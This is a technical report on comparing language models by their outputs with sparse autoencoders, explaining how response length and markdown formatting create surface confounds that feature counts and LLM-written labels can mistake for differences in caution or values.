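# Surface confounds when language models are compared by their outputs

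## How a sparse autoencoder turns two sets of responses into a list of differences

Comparing language models by their outputs, also called model diffing, means giving two or more models the same prompts and searching the responses for systematic differences. Researchers do this because an ordinary evaluation measures only what its designers thought to test. A coding benchmark, for example, will not reveal that a new release has begun to give reckless financial advice. Comparing outputs does not require deciding in advance what to test. It also requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect.

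Two models can differ in many ways that have little to do with character. One may write four paragraphs where the other writes one, use more tables, slip into Chinese, or decline requests with a fixed apology. An open-ended search picks up all of these differences. It reports its findings as short English sentences about what a model does more often, and these sentences can easily describe a difference in length or layout as a difference in caution or values. How that happens depends on the details of the search. The version with the most explicit details uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research.

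### Tokens, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every token, the token's activations, and these numbers carry information about the token and its context. Taken one at a time, they mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites them as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write this encoding step as

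$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

where **x** is the list of activations for one token, **a** is the new and longer list, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights **W** and **b**. Training has two aims. A second formula, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$, should recover the original activations as closely as possible, and only a few entries of **a** should be active on any one token. Under that pressure the entries tend to specialise. One is active on text about dogs, another on legal disclaimers. These entries are the SAE's features (some papers say "latents").

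A feature is at first only an index number, so it needs a label. Following earlier practice, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and ask for a label that fits only the first group. The label is therefore a guess from twenty snippets, though sometimes a very good one. The labels also cover both content and form without distinguishing them. Among their examples, one feature responds to discussions of renewable energy and another to German punctuation at the end of a sentence.

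Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot logs. It has 65,536 features, of which about 121 are active on an average token. The researchers found existing labels for 61,521 of the features. Part of the gap may exist because Goodfire removed toxic features before release. That removal can make harmful behaviour harder to catch, because if the feature for some kind of dangerous content is missing, the SAE can pick up that content only through other properties of the text, such as its phrasing or tone.

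### From two piles of text to a ranked list

Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues instead use an SAE to analyze text that other models wrote. Their reader model, Llama 3.3 70B with its SAE, takes responses as input and produces feature activations. The method doesn't use the internals of the models being compared.

Some model comparisons apply an SAE to data other than the models' responses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) trains one on fixed passages of text, together with the probabilities that two models assign to each word, and looks for contexts where one model predicts the words better than the other. Neither model writes anything, so differences in length or in the use of bullet points cannot affect the comparison. However, the method finds differences in prediction, which are only an indirect measure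 of how the models behave when a user asks them something.

The reader-model procedure begins with shared prompts. To compare chat models, Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people question chatbots and vote on the answers. They kept every text below 2,048 tokens, the limit of the SAE's interface.

Each response now has 65,536 numbers for every one of its tokens. Max-pooling reduces these to a single list per response by keeping only the highest activation that each feature reaches anywhere in it:

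$$v_i(r) = \max_{t}\; a_{t,i}$$

Here *i* is the feature, *r* is the response and *t* runs over the response's tokens. Nick and Lily, the project's two first authors, explain why they use the maximum in a reply under their August 2025 LessWrong post. They cared more about the largest extent to which a text has a property than about its average presence, and they wanted each document's description to leave out incidental facts such as its length. They add that they did not thoroughly investigate other ways of pooling. The aim is sensible, but a maximum over more tokens has more chances to rise above zero, so the description still depends partly on length.

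The next step discards the size of the maximum and asks only whether the feature was active at all. Feature frequency is the share of a model's responses for which the answer is yes, and the frequency difference is one model's share minus the other's:

$$F_A(i) = \frac{\#\{\,r \in A : v_i(r) > 0\,\}}{\#A} \qquad\qquad D(i) = F_A(i) - F_B(i)$$

Suppose a feature is active somewhere in 420 of Model A's 1,000 responses and in 310 of Model B's. Its frequencies are 0.42 and 0.31, and its frequency difference is 0.11. A feature that is active on one token of an 800-token answer counts as much as one that is active throughout. When comparing one model with several others, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the others, so a large positive difference means that the feature appears in none of the other models' responses nearly as often.

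They define the count inconsistently, requiring more than one activated token in a document in their main text but at least one in their appendix. The appendix definition fits max-pooling, where a single active token is enough. It also fits the restatement by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, who treat a feature as active when its value exceeds zero. The rest of this report uses the "at least one token" definition of feature frequency.

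### From features to sentences

There are too many differences to read all 65,536, so Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 features with the largest differences, all above 0.03, or 30 responses in 1,000. Since the existing labels can be inaccurate, they have a language model write a new label for each feature from ten documents in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it is not. They then have a language model condense these features into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a kind of response that is more common on one side. They instruct it to look for the most "significant, interesting" differences and to disregard any feature whose description does not match the marked tokens.

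In the last step, a judge, also a language model, checks the hypotheses. It receives one hypothesis and one response at a time and answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no when unsure. Jiang and colleagues compare the rates of yes and call a hypothesis valid if they differ by more than one percentage point. This threshold is low, though many of their reported differences far exceed it. The more important limit is that the judge decides only whether a response has the property in the hypothesis. A yes or no about a single response cannot establish why the response has that property or whether the description captures what really separates the two models.

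Jiang and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds known differences, using film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot responses in a range of assigned tones. They had GPT-5 score how closely the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5 on its own, given the two sets of text and asked for the main difference, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

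So the method does recover planted differences. For the "organized" tone, the system prompt told the model to lay out its answer as a list of frequently asked questions, and the top feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". This fairly counts as a partial success, since the researchers planted a layout and the SAE found one. But because the test gives credit for finding differences in form, it cannot show how often such differences will be mistaken for deeper ones when nothing has been planted.

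### What the pipeline found in Grok-4

The best-known result concerns xAI's Grok-4. Jiang and colleagues compared its responses to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They report that, after the judge's check, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities at least 20 percentage points more often than each of the others and invited further interaction at least 46 points more often.

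Their example is a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many eggs have left "the basket". Grok-4 points out the mismatch, considers what the question might mean, and asks for more context so that it can reassess. This is a real case of clarifying an ambiguity. The general claim is harder to assess, because no entry in the full list of verified hypotheses matches "clarifies ambiguities, +20%" in both wording and size. The entry on asking the user for more context is +45.6, and the two entries near 20 concern disclaimers about reliability (+20.4) and admissions of having missed what the user wanted (+19.3).

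The entry on asking for context is also suspiciously close to the one on offering continued help, which is at +46.3. GPT-5 comes closest to Grok-4 in both, and a single closing line such as "let me know" could fit both descriptions. Grok-4 may check what users mean unusually often, or it may tend to end with a friendly sentence whatever the question. The percentages are compatible with either explanation or a mix of both.

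For other models, the largest differences are more plainly about form. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they are markdown tables (+38.1) and garbled special characters (+35.4). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest is an opening such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!" (+50.9). These findings are true, and nobody would mistake the tables for a value, but they show how large the differences of form are among the features used to generate hypotheses.

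Jiang and colleagues describe no control for length or formatting in this comparison. Neither their appendix on comparing model outputs nor their instructions to the judge contain one. The limit of 2,048 tokens caps the longest texts but doesn't make the two sides equal in length. The researchers knew that features can be purely formal, since in a separate search for properties that occur together, they had a language model discard features with syntactic labels as less interesting. They mention no such filter for the comparison of models.

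### A language model in place of the SAE

A more obvious approach is to give both responses to a language model and ask how they differ. Jiang and colleagues built two baselines of this kind, and Kempf and colleagues describe a refined version with four steps. First, a language model reads a prompt with its two responses and lists the qualitative differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly. Second, the researchers replace the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, convert each difference into a numerical representation of its meaning, and cluster these representations, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. Third, a language model summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis. Fourth, the researchers use the original attributions to determine which model shows the property more, and discard any cluster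 in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences. The remaining hypotheses have the form "Model A does X more than Model B", the same form as the results of the SAE method.

This approach needs no dictionary of features, and it can detect properties of a whole response, such as being short, that no single token shows. But it uses more tokens. When Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, they used 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 and 27.5 million with their two baselines, partly because an SAE's output can be reused, while a language model has to read the responses again for each new comparison. The two approaches were about equally accurate in the head-to-head test by Kempf and colleagues. This approach has no built-in advantage on surface differences, because a language model that lists whatever distinguishes two responses will list their layout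 too. "Style" is the first category that Jiang and colleagues suggest to the language model.

Kempf and colleagues also added the prompt to the reader model's input in the SAE method, where Jiang and colleagues had used only the response. They did this because "Yes, you should do it" can be kind or terrible advice depending on the question. They then pool over the response tokens alone, so the features can reflect what the response was answering, while the count still covers only what the model wrote.

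### When a difference of form passes for a difference of character

A surface property is a property of a text's form, such as its length, markdown, language, or stock refusal phrases. A disposition is a tendency in what a model does or values, such as caution or willingness to give harmful advice. A surface confound is a surface property that causes a feature difference that someone then interprets as a disposition.

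Two hypothetical models answer questions about household repairs. Both tell the user to switch off the power before touching a socket, and they do so on the same prompts. Model A puts this advice under a bold heading, "Important note", which it also uses in most of its other answers, often for something harmless like a tip about paint. Model B writes plain paragraphs. A feature labelled "warnings and precautions" activates on the heading, and it is active in 60% of A's responses and 35% of B's. The summary reads "Model A is more cautious than Model B". The count is correct, but A warns of no danger that B leaves out. The heading is a surface confound because it produces the 25-point difference that the summary attributes to a cautious disposition.

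Something similar seems to have happened in Jiang and colleagues' results. They compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text whose language component grew out of Vicuna. The main text describes the leading difference as nonsensical artifacts such as "everybody" or "nobody", and its example is a standard refusal that ends with a stray remark about what nobody likes. In the longer list of hypotheses, the leading difference for the same pair is that LLaVA-Next appeals to common or collective knowledge in ways that imply consensus. The figures differ (+8.6 and +15.9), so the two entries may not rest on identical counts. If they describe the same stray words, as seems likely, the entry in the longer list wrongly presents a glitch as a rhetorical habit.

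Feature labels can mislead in this way even when only one model is studied. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features of Llama-3.1-8B that had seemed to indicate reasoning. It used a language model to try to falsify that interpretation for a sample of 37 features, and the model classified all 37 as confounds, 30 of them with high confidence. This rate may not carry over to a comparison of two chatbots, because the classifications came from a language model and the SAE was different from Goodfire's. The result still counts against the assumption that a feature with a psychological label tracks something psychological.

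Relabelling and the judge offer little protection, because both use the same text as the original count. A new label for the feature in the repair example would come from responses full of "Important note" headings, and a judge reading them may well agree that they sound cautious. The list is also limited to 200 features and the summary to ten hypotheses, so a large difference in layout, spread over dozens of related features, can leave no room for a small difference in conduct.

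The differences in form can be very large. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice and found that responses averaged 495.8 tokens for the original and 68.1 for the fine-tuned model. Max-pooling takes a feature's highest activation across the tokens in a response, feature frequency counts the responses in which the feature is active, and the labels and verdicts describe the same text. Because every step depends on that text, changing its amount or form changes the counts.

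## Why longer responses activate more features

Feature frequency counts a response if the feature is active on at least one token, so a longer response is more likely to be counted, even when two models write in exactly the same way sentence by sentence. Simple probability gives the size of this effect, which is very large when response lengths differ as much as the two Qwen models' do.

### The counting effect

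Suppose that a feature is active on any given token with probability *p*, whatever happens on the other tokens. It is then inactive on one token with probability $1-p$, and inactive on all *T* tokens of a response with probability $(1-p)^T$. The chance that it is active at least once is

$$F(T) = 1 - (1-p)^{T}$$

A realistic value for *p* is about 0.002. The mean rate in the Goodfire SAE is 0.0018 per feature (121 active features out of 65,536), though some features have much higher or lower rates.

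In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, responses averaged 68.1 tokens for the fine-tuned Qwen model and 495.8 tokens for the original. If both models produce a feature at the same rate per token, *p* = 0.002, a response of 68.1 tokens contains it with probability $1-0.998^{68.1}$, or 13%, and a response of 495.8 tokens contains it with probability 63%. The feature's frequency then differs by 50 percentage points between the models, even though its rate per token is the same.

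Suppose the feature's label is "mentions exceptions to a rule". The resulting hypothesis would be that the original model is more thorough about exceptions. Its longer answers do contain more of them, but the fine-tuned model may mention fewer only because its answers are shorter.

The gap depends on how common the feature is. If the feature is very rare, hardly any response contains it, short or long. If it is very common, nearly all of them do. In between, with $T_1$ for the shorter length and $T_2$ for the longer, the gap is

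$$G(p) = (1-p)^{T_1} - (1-p)^{T_2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where

$$(1-p)^{T_2-T_1} = \frac{T_1}{T_2}$$

For the Qwen pair the right-hand side is 0.137, which gives *p* = 0.0046 and a gap of 63 points.

| Rate per token (*p*) | Frequency at 68.1 tokens | Frequency at 495.8 tokens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 3% | 22% | 19 |
| 0.002 | 13% | 63% | 50 |
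| 0.0046 | 27% | 90% | 63 |
| 0.02 | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 100% | 3 |

With these two lengths, the difference in length alone puts a feature over Jiang and colleagues' 3-point threshold if the feature is active anywhere between once in 14,000 tokens and once in 20. Most features of interest fall in that range, so the threshold removes very little. The list is therefore determined mainly by the limit of 200 features, which favours features whose rates are near the peak of the length effect, and a real ten-point difference in behaviour could easily be left out.

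The Qwen pair is an extreme case, but the effect doesn't need an extreme case. The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Writing *r* for $T_1/T_2$, it is

$$G_{max} = (1-r)\,r^{\,r/(1-r)}$$

Even if one model's answers are only 10% longer than the other's, say 440 tokens against 400, the peak is 3.5 points, which is still above the threshold. Most users would find two chatbots with this difference equally talkative.

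These figures assume that every response has the average length, but real responses vary. Variation lowers the frequency because the curve flattens as *T* grows, so the extra tokens in a long response add less than the missing tokens in a short one take away. If half of the original model's responses had 100 tokens and the other half 891.6, the average would still be 495.8, but at *p* = 0.002 the frequency would be 51% instead of 63%. A careful estimate therefore needs the whole distribution of lengths. Kempf and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and without that limit the original model's average length might have been higher.

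The counting effect always favours the model that writes more, which makes differences in the other direction more credible. To appear in 63% of responses of 68.1 tokens, a feature would need a rate of about 0.0145 per token, seven times the rate needed at 495.8 tokens. One of the SAE hypotheses for the Qwen pair is that the fine-tuned model uses more connecting words, such as "and" or "to", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The other model's longer responses have far more room for the word "and", so counting cannot explain why the feature appeared in more of the fine-tuned model's shorter ones. The feature probably responds to the harmful sentences as well as to the connecting words.

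Kempf and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's responses were shorter by a factor of seven, but only the method based on a language model detected this. Its hypothesis about length identified the right model in 94% of the held-out pairs to which it applied. The SAE method's hypotheses did not mention length. Instead, the difference in length appears in the SAE results as many other differences, each with its own label.

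### When tokens are not independent

The formula assumes that each token is an independent draw. Real text violates this assumption in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

Features often activate in bursts. A feature for legal disclaimers will probably be active on several tokens of the same disclaimer and then on none for a long time. The gap therefore depends on how often a run of active tokens begins. If a feature with an overall rate of 0.002 always comes in runs of ten tokens, a run begins on only one token in 5,000. The frequencies for the Qwen lengths then fall to about 1% and 9%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 8. Bursts can also widen the gap. A feature that is active on 5% of tokens gives a gap of only 3 points if the tokens are independent, because almost every response contains it. If the same activations come in runs of ten, the gap is again about 63 points.

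Features at the far end of this scale stay active through a whole response. A feature for the topic of dogs might be active from the first line of an answer about dogs to the last. Its frequency is then the share of answers that are about dogs, which response length almost doesn't affect.

Many features do not seem to behave this way. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that even features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions in a text, and not strongly on neighbouring tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens of the vocabulary. Such a feature activates whenever one of its words appears, which is more likely in a longer text.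 The study ranked features by their apparent link to reasoning, so the percentages may differ for an SAE as a whole. Still, a feature that depends on a few scattered words is much closer to the formula than the dog feature is.

Longer responses don't have more chances to activate features that belong to the opening, such as "Certainly!", because each response has only one opening, whether 60 or 600 tokens follow it. The same should hold for closing phrases, except that generation stops at 1,024 tokens. Responses that reach this limit are cut off before they end, so the model that writes shorter responses will have more endings. This may explain a result from another of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons, between Google's gemma-2-9b-it and a fine-tuned version that writes shorter responses. One SAE hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model tends to conclude a thought and immediately follow it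 with the end-of-text token, which every finished response does.

The prompts also limit this effect. A feature for cooking instructions has no reason to activate in an answer about tax, however long the answer is. If only a tenth of the prompts give a feature any chance to activate, length alone can produce a gap of at most a tenth of 63 points, or about 6 points, which is still twice the threshold.

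### Longer responses contain other kinds of passage

In practice, a longer response usually adds different kinds of content, not just more of the same. For example, when asked how long to boil an egg, one model gives only a time. Another gives the time, then uses 400 more tokens to explain how altitude affects it, add a table for soft and hard yolks, and offer a recipe.

Length also affects feature activation by changing what the text contains. When the only difference is the number of tokens, both models have the same rate per token, so dividing by the number of tokens removes the difference. This doesn't work when the content differs, because the rate itself changes. If only the long answers include examples, a feature for examples will have a higher average in the long answers even after dividing.

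Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, came across this in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which human raters chose between two responses to the same prompt. They compared chosen responses with rejected ones rather than one model's responses with another's, but the procedure is otherwise very similar to a model comparison. Unusually, their SAE's training encouraged a fifth of its features to keep similar values on neighbouring tokens, with the aim of capturing meaning better than grammar. For the first 1,000 samples, they averaged each feature over all the tokens of a sequence, then subtracted the average for chosen responses from the average for rejected ones.

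Some of the largest differences were expected in data about harmful requests. "Crime and malicious activities" was higher in the rejected responses by 0.0600, and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" by 0.0442. But "transition words and phrases" (0.0634), "legal and formal language" (0.0576) and "quotes and speech" (0.0522) all ranked above violence. Safety raters probably didn't reject responses for using formal prose or quotation marks, so the list shouldn't be taken at face value.

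Bhalla and colleagues suspected that response length was a confound. Rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). The researchers then checked, pair by pair, whether the difference in a feature's activation correlated with the difference in length. The Pearson correlation was much greater for the features they had suspected of being confounded than for those they considered relevant to safety. This supports the way they had sorted the features beforehand. Length may still influence the features for crime and violence, but less strongly.

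Individual pairs show how longer responses activate more features. In one pair, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The chosen response only agrees to talk about it, while the rejected response explains the scheme over several sentences and includes the phrase "in other words". This pair has one of the greatest differences in "transition words and phrases", since a one-sentence reply has no sentences to connect. For "legal and formal language", one of the pairs compares a couple of short sentences about immigration with a reply that quotes an article at length.

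Raters often had to choose between a harmful response and a useless one, and they consistently preferred the useless one. The harmful response was long because it complied with the request. Two models could easily differ in the same way, with one complying and the other deflecting. The comparison would then list formal language and quotations alongside the more important difference in compliance. Length would be partly a result of the disposition under study, which complicates any attempt to adjust for it.

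Response length may be reflected even in the activations at a single point in a response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 500 mathematics problems. They divided its reasoning into steps, took one activation from the end of each step, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations. They then identified the most active features in steps from responses under 1,000 tokens and in steps from responses over 8,000. On a two-dimensional map of the SAE's directions, the two sets of features formed distinct clusters, compact for short responses and more spread out for long ones. The separation was weak in early layers and clearer in the middle and later ones.

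Since each activation comes from one step, dividing by response length would not remove such a difference. But harder problems tend to produce longer answers, so the clusters may reflect difficulty, or the rechecking that comes with it. The long responses also supply many more steps, and Zhang and colleagues judge how active a feature is by its largest value. If they take that maximum over all the steps in a group, the counting effect returns and could explain the wider spread of the second cluster. Their separation score is normalised across layers, so it shows where the separation is strongest but not how strong it is.

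### What each way of pooling hides

Jiang and colleagues list the way they aggregate features among the choices that others could refine. Apart from max-pooling, there are two obvious options. Mean-pooling takes a feature's average activation over the tokens of a response:

$$\bar{v}_i(r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,i}$$

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) both used this rule, and the latter averaged each feature's activation over every token position in its texts. The other option is to count the tokens on which a feature is active per 1,000 tokens of text, regardless of how strong the activations are.

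Both options divide by length, but that does not make them better than a yes-or-no count in every case, as three invented features show. The lengths are again 68.1 and 495.8 tokens, and each cell lists the value for the shorter length first.

| How the feature behaves | Feature frequency | Active tokens per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on any token with probability 0.002 | 13% and 63% | 2 and 2 |
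| Active on one ten-token warning in every response | 100% and 100% | 147 and 20 |
| Active on a 50-token example that only long responses include | 0% and 100% | 0 and 101 |

The frequency is misleading in the first row, and the rate is misleading in the second. Both models in the second row warn the user exactly once per answer, but the rate of warnings is seven times as high for the short answers. A researcher who switched from frequencies to rates to remove a bias towards long responses would have introduced one towards short responses. The right measure depends on how the behaviour should grow with the length of the text. A response normally contains only one greeting, refusal or warning, so frequency suits these behaviours. Hedging words and technical terms recur as the text goes on, so a rate suits them better. An SAE has thousands of features of both kinds, so no single measure suits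 them all.

The two measures agree in the third row, but neither shows whether the model that writes examples is more inclined to illustrate its points or just has more room to in a longer response.

Max-pooling followed by a yes-or-no count also has a ceiling. In responses of 495.8 tokens, features with rates of 0.05 and 0.10 both appear practically every time, so one model could hedge twice as often per paragraph as another and the frequency difference would be zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests whether features respond to meaning or to properties such as script and wording, reports a related problem. With features from Gemma-3-27B, its results clustered near 1.0 under max-pooling and varied erratically from layer to layer under mean-pooling. The study used only the last token's features, which separated its test conditions best. This avoids the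 counting effect but would work poorly for chatbot responses, which may end in a stock closing line or a sentence cut off by the generation limit.

Mean-pooling also has a weakness: it can't distinguish a strong, brief activation from a weak, sustained one. A feature that reaches an activation of 10 on one token of a 500-token response and is zero on the rest has the same mean as a feature that stays at 0.02 throughout. The first might reflect a single alarming sentence, and the second a slight tone throughout the response. For rare, serious behaviour, this supports Nick and Lily's choice of the maximum.

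A feature's activation rate also depends on whether the researcher averages the rates of individual responses or divides all the active tokens by all the tokens. If 999 responses averaging 68.1 tokens never activate a feature, and one response gets stuck in a loop and activates it on all 1,024 of its tokens, averaging over responses gives a rate of 1 per 1,000, while dividing the totals gives almost 15 per 1,000. Fine-tuned models occasionally produce such loops, so with the second method a single broken response can create an apparent difference between models.

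Another option is to average before the SAE instead of after it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* trains its SAE on the mean of a model's internal activations over a whole span of text, so that each feature describes the span. Longer responses then no longer get extra chances to activate features, since every response contributes one vector whatever its length. Differences in content still affect which features activate, because the mean for an answer with three examples differs from the mean for an answer with none.

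It is practical to report both the frequency and the rate, because both come from the same activations and the reader model does not have to read anything again. When a model leads on both measures, counting alone is unlikely to explain the lead. When one model leads on frequency and another on rate, the feature probably belongs to the first or second row of the table, and reading a few responses should show which.

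The formula also supplies a baseline for frequencies. If a feature appears in a share $F_{long}$ of the long responses, the same habit in shorter responses predicts

$$F_{short} = 1 - (1 - F_{long})^{T_1/T_2}$$

Suppose that a feature for reckless suggestions appears in 63% of the original Qwen model's responses and 30% of the fine-tuned model's. At the fine-tuned model's response length of 68.1 tokens, the original's rate predicts only 13%. The fine-tuned model's 30% is more than twice that, and this excess deserves a closer look than the raw 33-point difference, which makes the original look more reckless. Because the calculation starts from the share of responses containing the feature instead of the number of active tokens, it is also fairly reliable for features that activate in bursts. It fails for features tied to openings and closings, and it doesn't correct for differences in composition,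 which requires comparing responses of similar length or cutting them to the same length.

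## How formatting and markdown fill the list of differences

Even when two models write responses of equal length, one may use headed sections, bullets and bold type while the other writes plain paragraphs. Chat models format text with markdown, which marks formatting with ordinary characters. Hashes at the start of a line make a heading, double asterisks make bold type, and pipes (vertical bars) separate the cells of a table. The reader model receives these characters as tokens like any others, so the SAE has features for them.

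Layout alone is often enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the words of each response with a filler and kept only six markdown elements: bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks. They trained a classifier to guess which model had written each response. It was right 73.1% of the time for five leading chat models of 2024 (chance is 20%) and 77.7% of the time for four smaller open-weight models (chance is 25%).

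### One habit, many features

Formatting characters make easy features for an SAE because they look the same every time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* offers a simplified model of why this matters. It treats the activations on a passage as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies from passage to passage:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

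Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and *a* is its strength, while $\mathbf{g}$ spreads the varying part over many other directions and *b* sets its size. The sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets any coordinate below that size to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the fixed amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a value of 0.8. If the varying part covers 100 directions, each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. By the study's formula, at most about 5% of the varying part's energy remains.

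The study's model is meant to describe cues such as the word "wait" in reasoning text, and it serves as motivation, since real SAEs are more complicated. But a pipe or a pair of asterisks fits the description of a fixed cue even better than a word does. Good organisation is more like the varying part, because it can take a different form in every answer.

Narrow features are common. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that about a quarter of the features it examined formed a cluster, each activating on fewer than 100 vocabulary tokens. A single table can therefore activate features for pipes, rows of hyphens, line breaks, bold column titles and the short noun phrases in the cells.

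An SAE may also represent one habit with different features in different contexts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how a narrow feature can take over a broader feature's role when the narrow property always comes with the broader one. The broader feature stays inactive in those cases. For example, a general bullet feature might be inactive on ingredient lists because a recipe feature already covers them.

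An invented example shows the effect on a ranked list. Model A formats 600 of its 1,000 responses as guides, and Model B formats 300 of its 1,000 that way. The formatting features are active only in these guides, and at the same rate in both models' guides. Model A also more often asks what the user meant and advises seeing a professional.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
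| Line break before a list item | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Bullet marker | 54% | 27% | 27 |
| Bold type | 48% | 24% | 24 |
| Colon introducing a list | 42% | 21% | 21 |
| Heading marker | 36% | 18% | 18 |
| Short noun phrase opening a list item | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Asks what the user meant | 22% | 10% | 12 |
| Table pipe | 18% | 9% | 9 |
| Advises seeing a professional | 15% | 8% | 7 |

Seven of the nine differences, including the top six, reflect the same formatting habit. A summary of only the top six would miss both differences in what the models tell the user.

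### Grouping features that fire together

Features that belong to one habit tend to be active in the same responses, so grouping them brings the list closer to the true number of differences. Jiang and colleagues use a suitable measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), when they search datasets for unexpected correlations:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

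$P(i)$ is the share of responses in which feature *i* is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which both *i* and *j* are. The result is 0 if the features appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other.

In Model A's guides, which make up 60% of its responses, bullets appear 90% of the time and bold type 80%. If the two are independent within guides, both appear in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43.2%, of all its responses. If they were independent across all responses, both would appear in only 0.54 × 0.48, or 25.9%, so their NPMI is 0.61. The weakest pair of formatting features in the table, noun phrases and pipes, scores 0.21. Asking what the user meant scores 0 with every formatting feature if it is unrelated to layout. Grouping entries that score above 0.2 therefore reduces the nine entries to three: layout, asking what the user meant, and advising a professional.

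Jiang and colleagues look for pairs above a cut-off of 0.6 in real data, which suits a search for striking correlations. In this example, the same cut-off would separate headings and tables from bullets, so one habit would again be counted several times. Calculating the measure separately for each model's responses also helps, because in a pooled set, any two features that Model A uses more will appear together slightly more often than chance, even if they are unrelated.

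*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two problems with raw counts of joint activation. Features active everywhere dominate the counts, and the counts don't distinguish features that encode the same thing from features that encode different things that often occur together. NPMI solves the first problem, because a feature active in every response scores 0 with every other feature. It doesn't solve the second, because code blocks and the topic of Python will still score highly together, although one is a layout and the other a subject.

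Token-level activity helps show which pairs to merge. Jiang and colleagues discard pairs that are mostly active on the same or consecutive tokens, because those correlations are trivial. For grouping, these pairs are the safest to merge. When a pair shares responses but not tokens, as headings and bullets do, a person needs to read a few examples.

The summary step of the SAE pipeline also merges overlapping features, but only after the cut to 200 features. It relies on the features' descriptions, which can be as different as "vertical bars" and "short noun phrases" for a single habit.

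### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Formatting dominated the differences that Kempf and colleagues found between the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. They compared responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With both the SAE method and the method based on a language model, they found that the preview used more formatting. A direct check of the responses showed that Markdown tables rose from 0.7% of responses in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview, and equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

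Their six example hypotheses, shortened here, are all about form. A judge looked for each one in 500 held-out pairs of responses. Three language models also rated how abstract each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 (a pattern of tokens) to 5 (a broad tendency in behaviour).

| Hypothesis | Method | Pairs where it applies | Correct model | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview uses tables to present organized and structured information | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
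| Preview uses more table syntax, specifically pipes and hyphens | SAE | 9.2% | 95.7% | 1.33 |
| Preview uses clear formatting, headings and sections | Language model | 87.4% | 70.0% | 3.0 |
| Preview uses more section headers and lists | SAE | 72.4% | 78.7% | 2.67 |
| Stable version prefers continuous narrative to segmented formats | Language model | 15.6% | 84.6% | 4.33 |
| Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | SAE | 18.8% | 78.7% | 2.67 |

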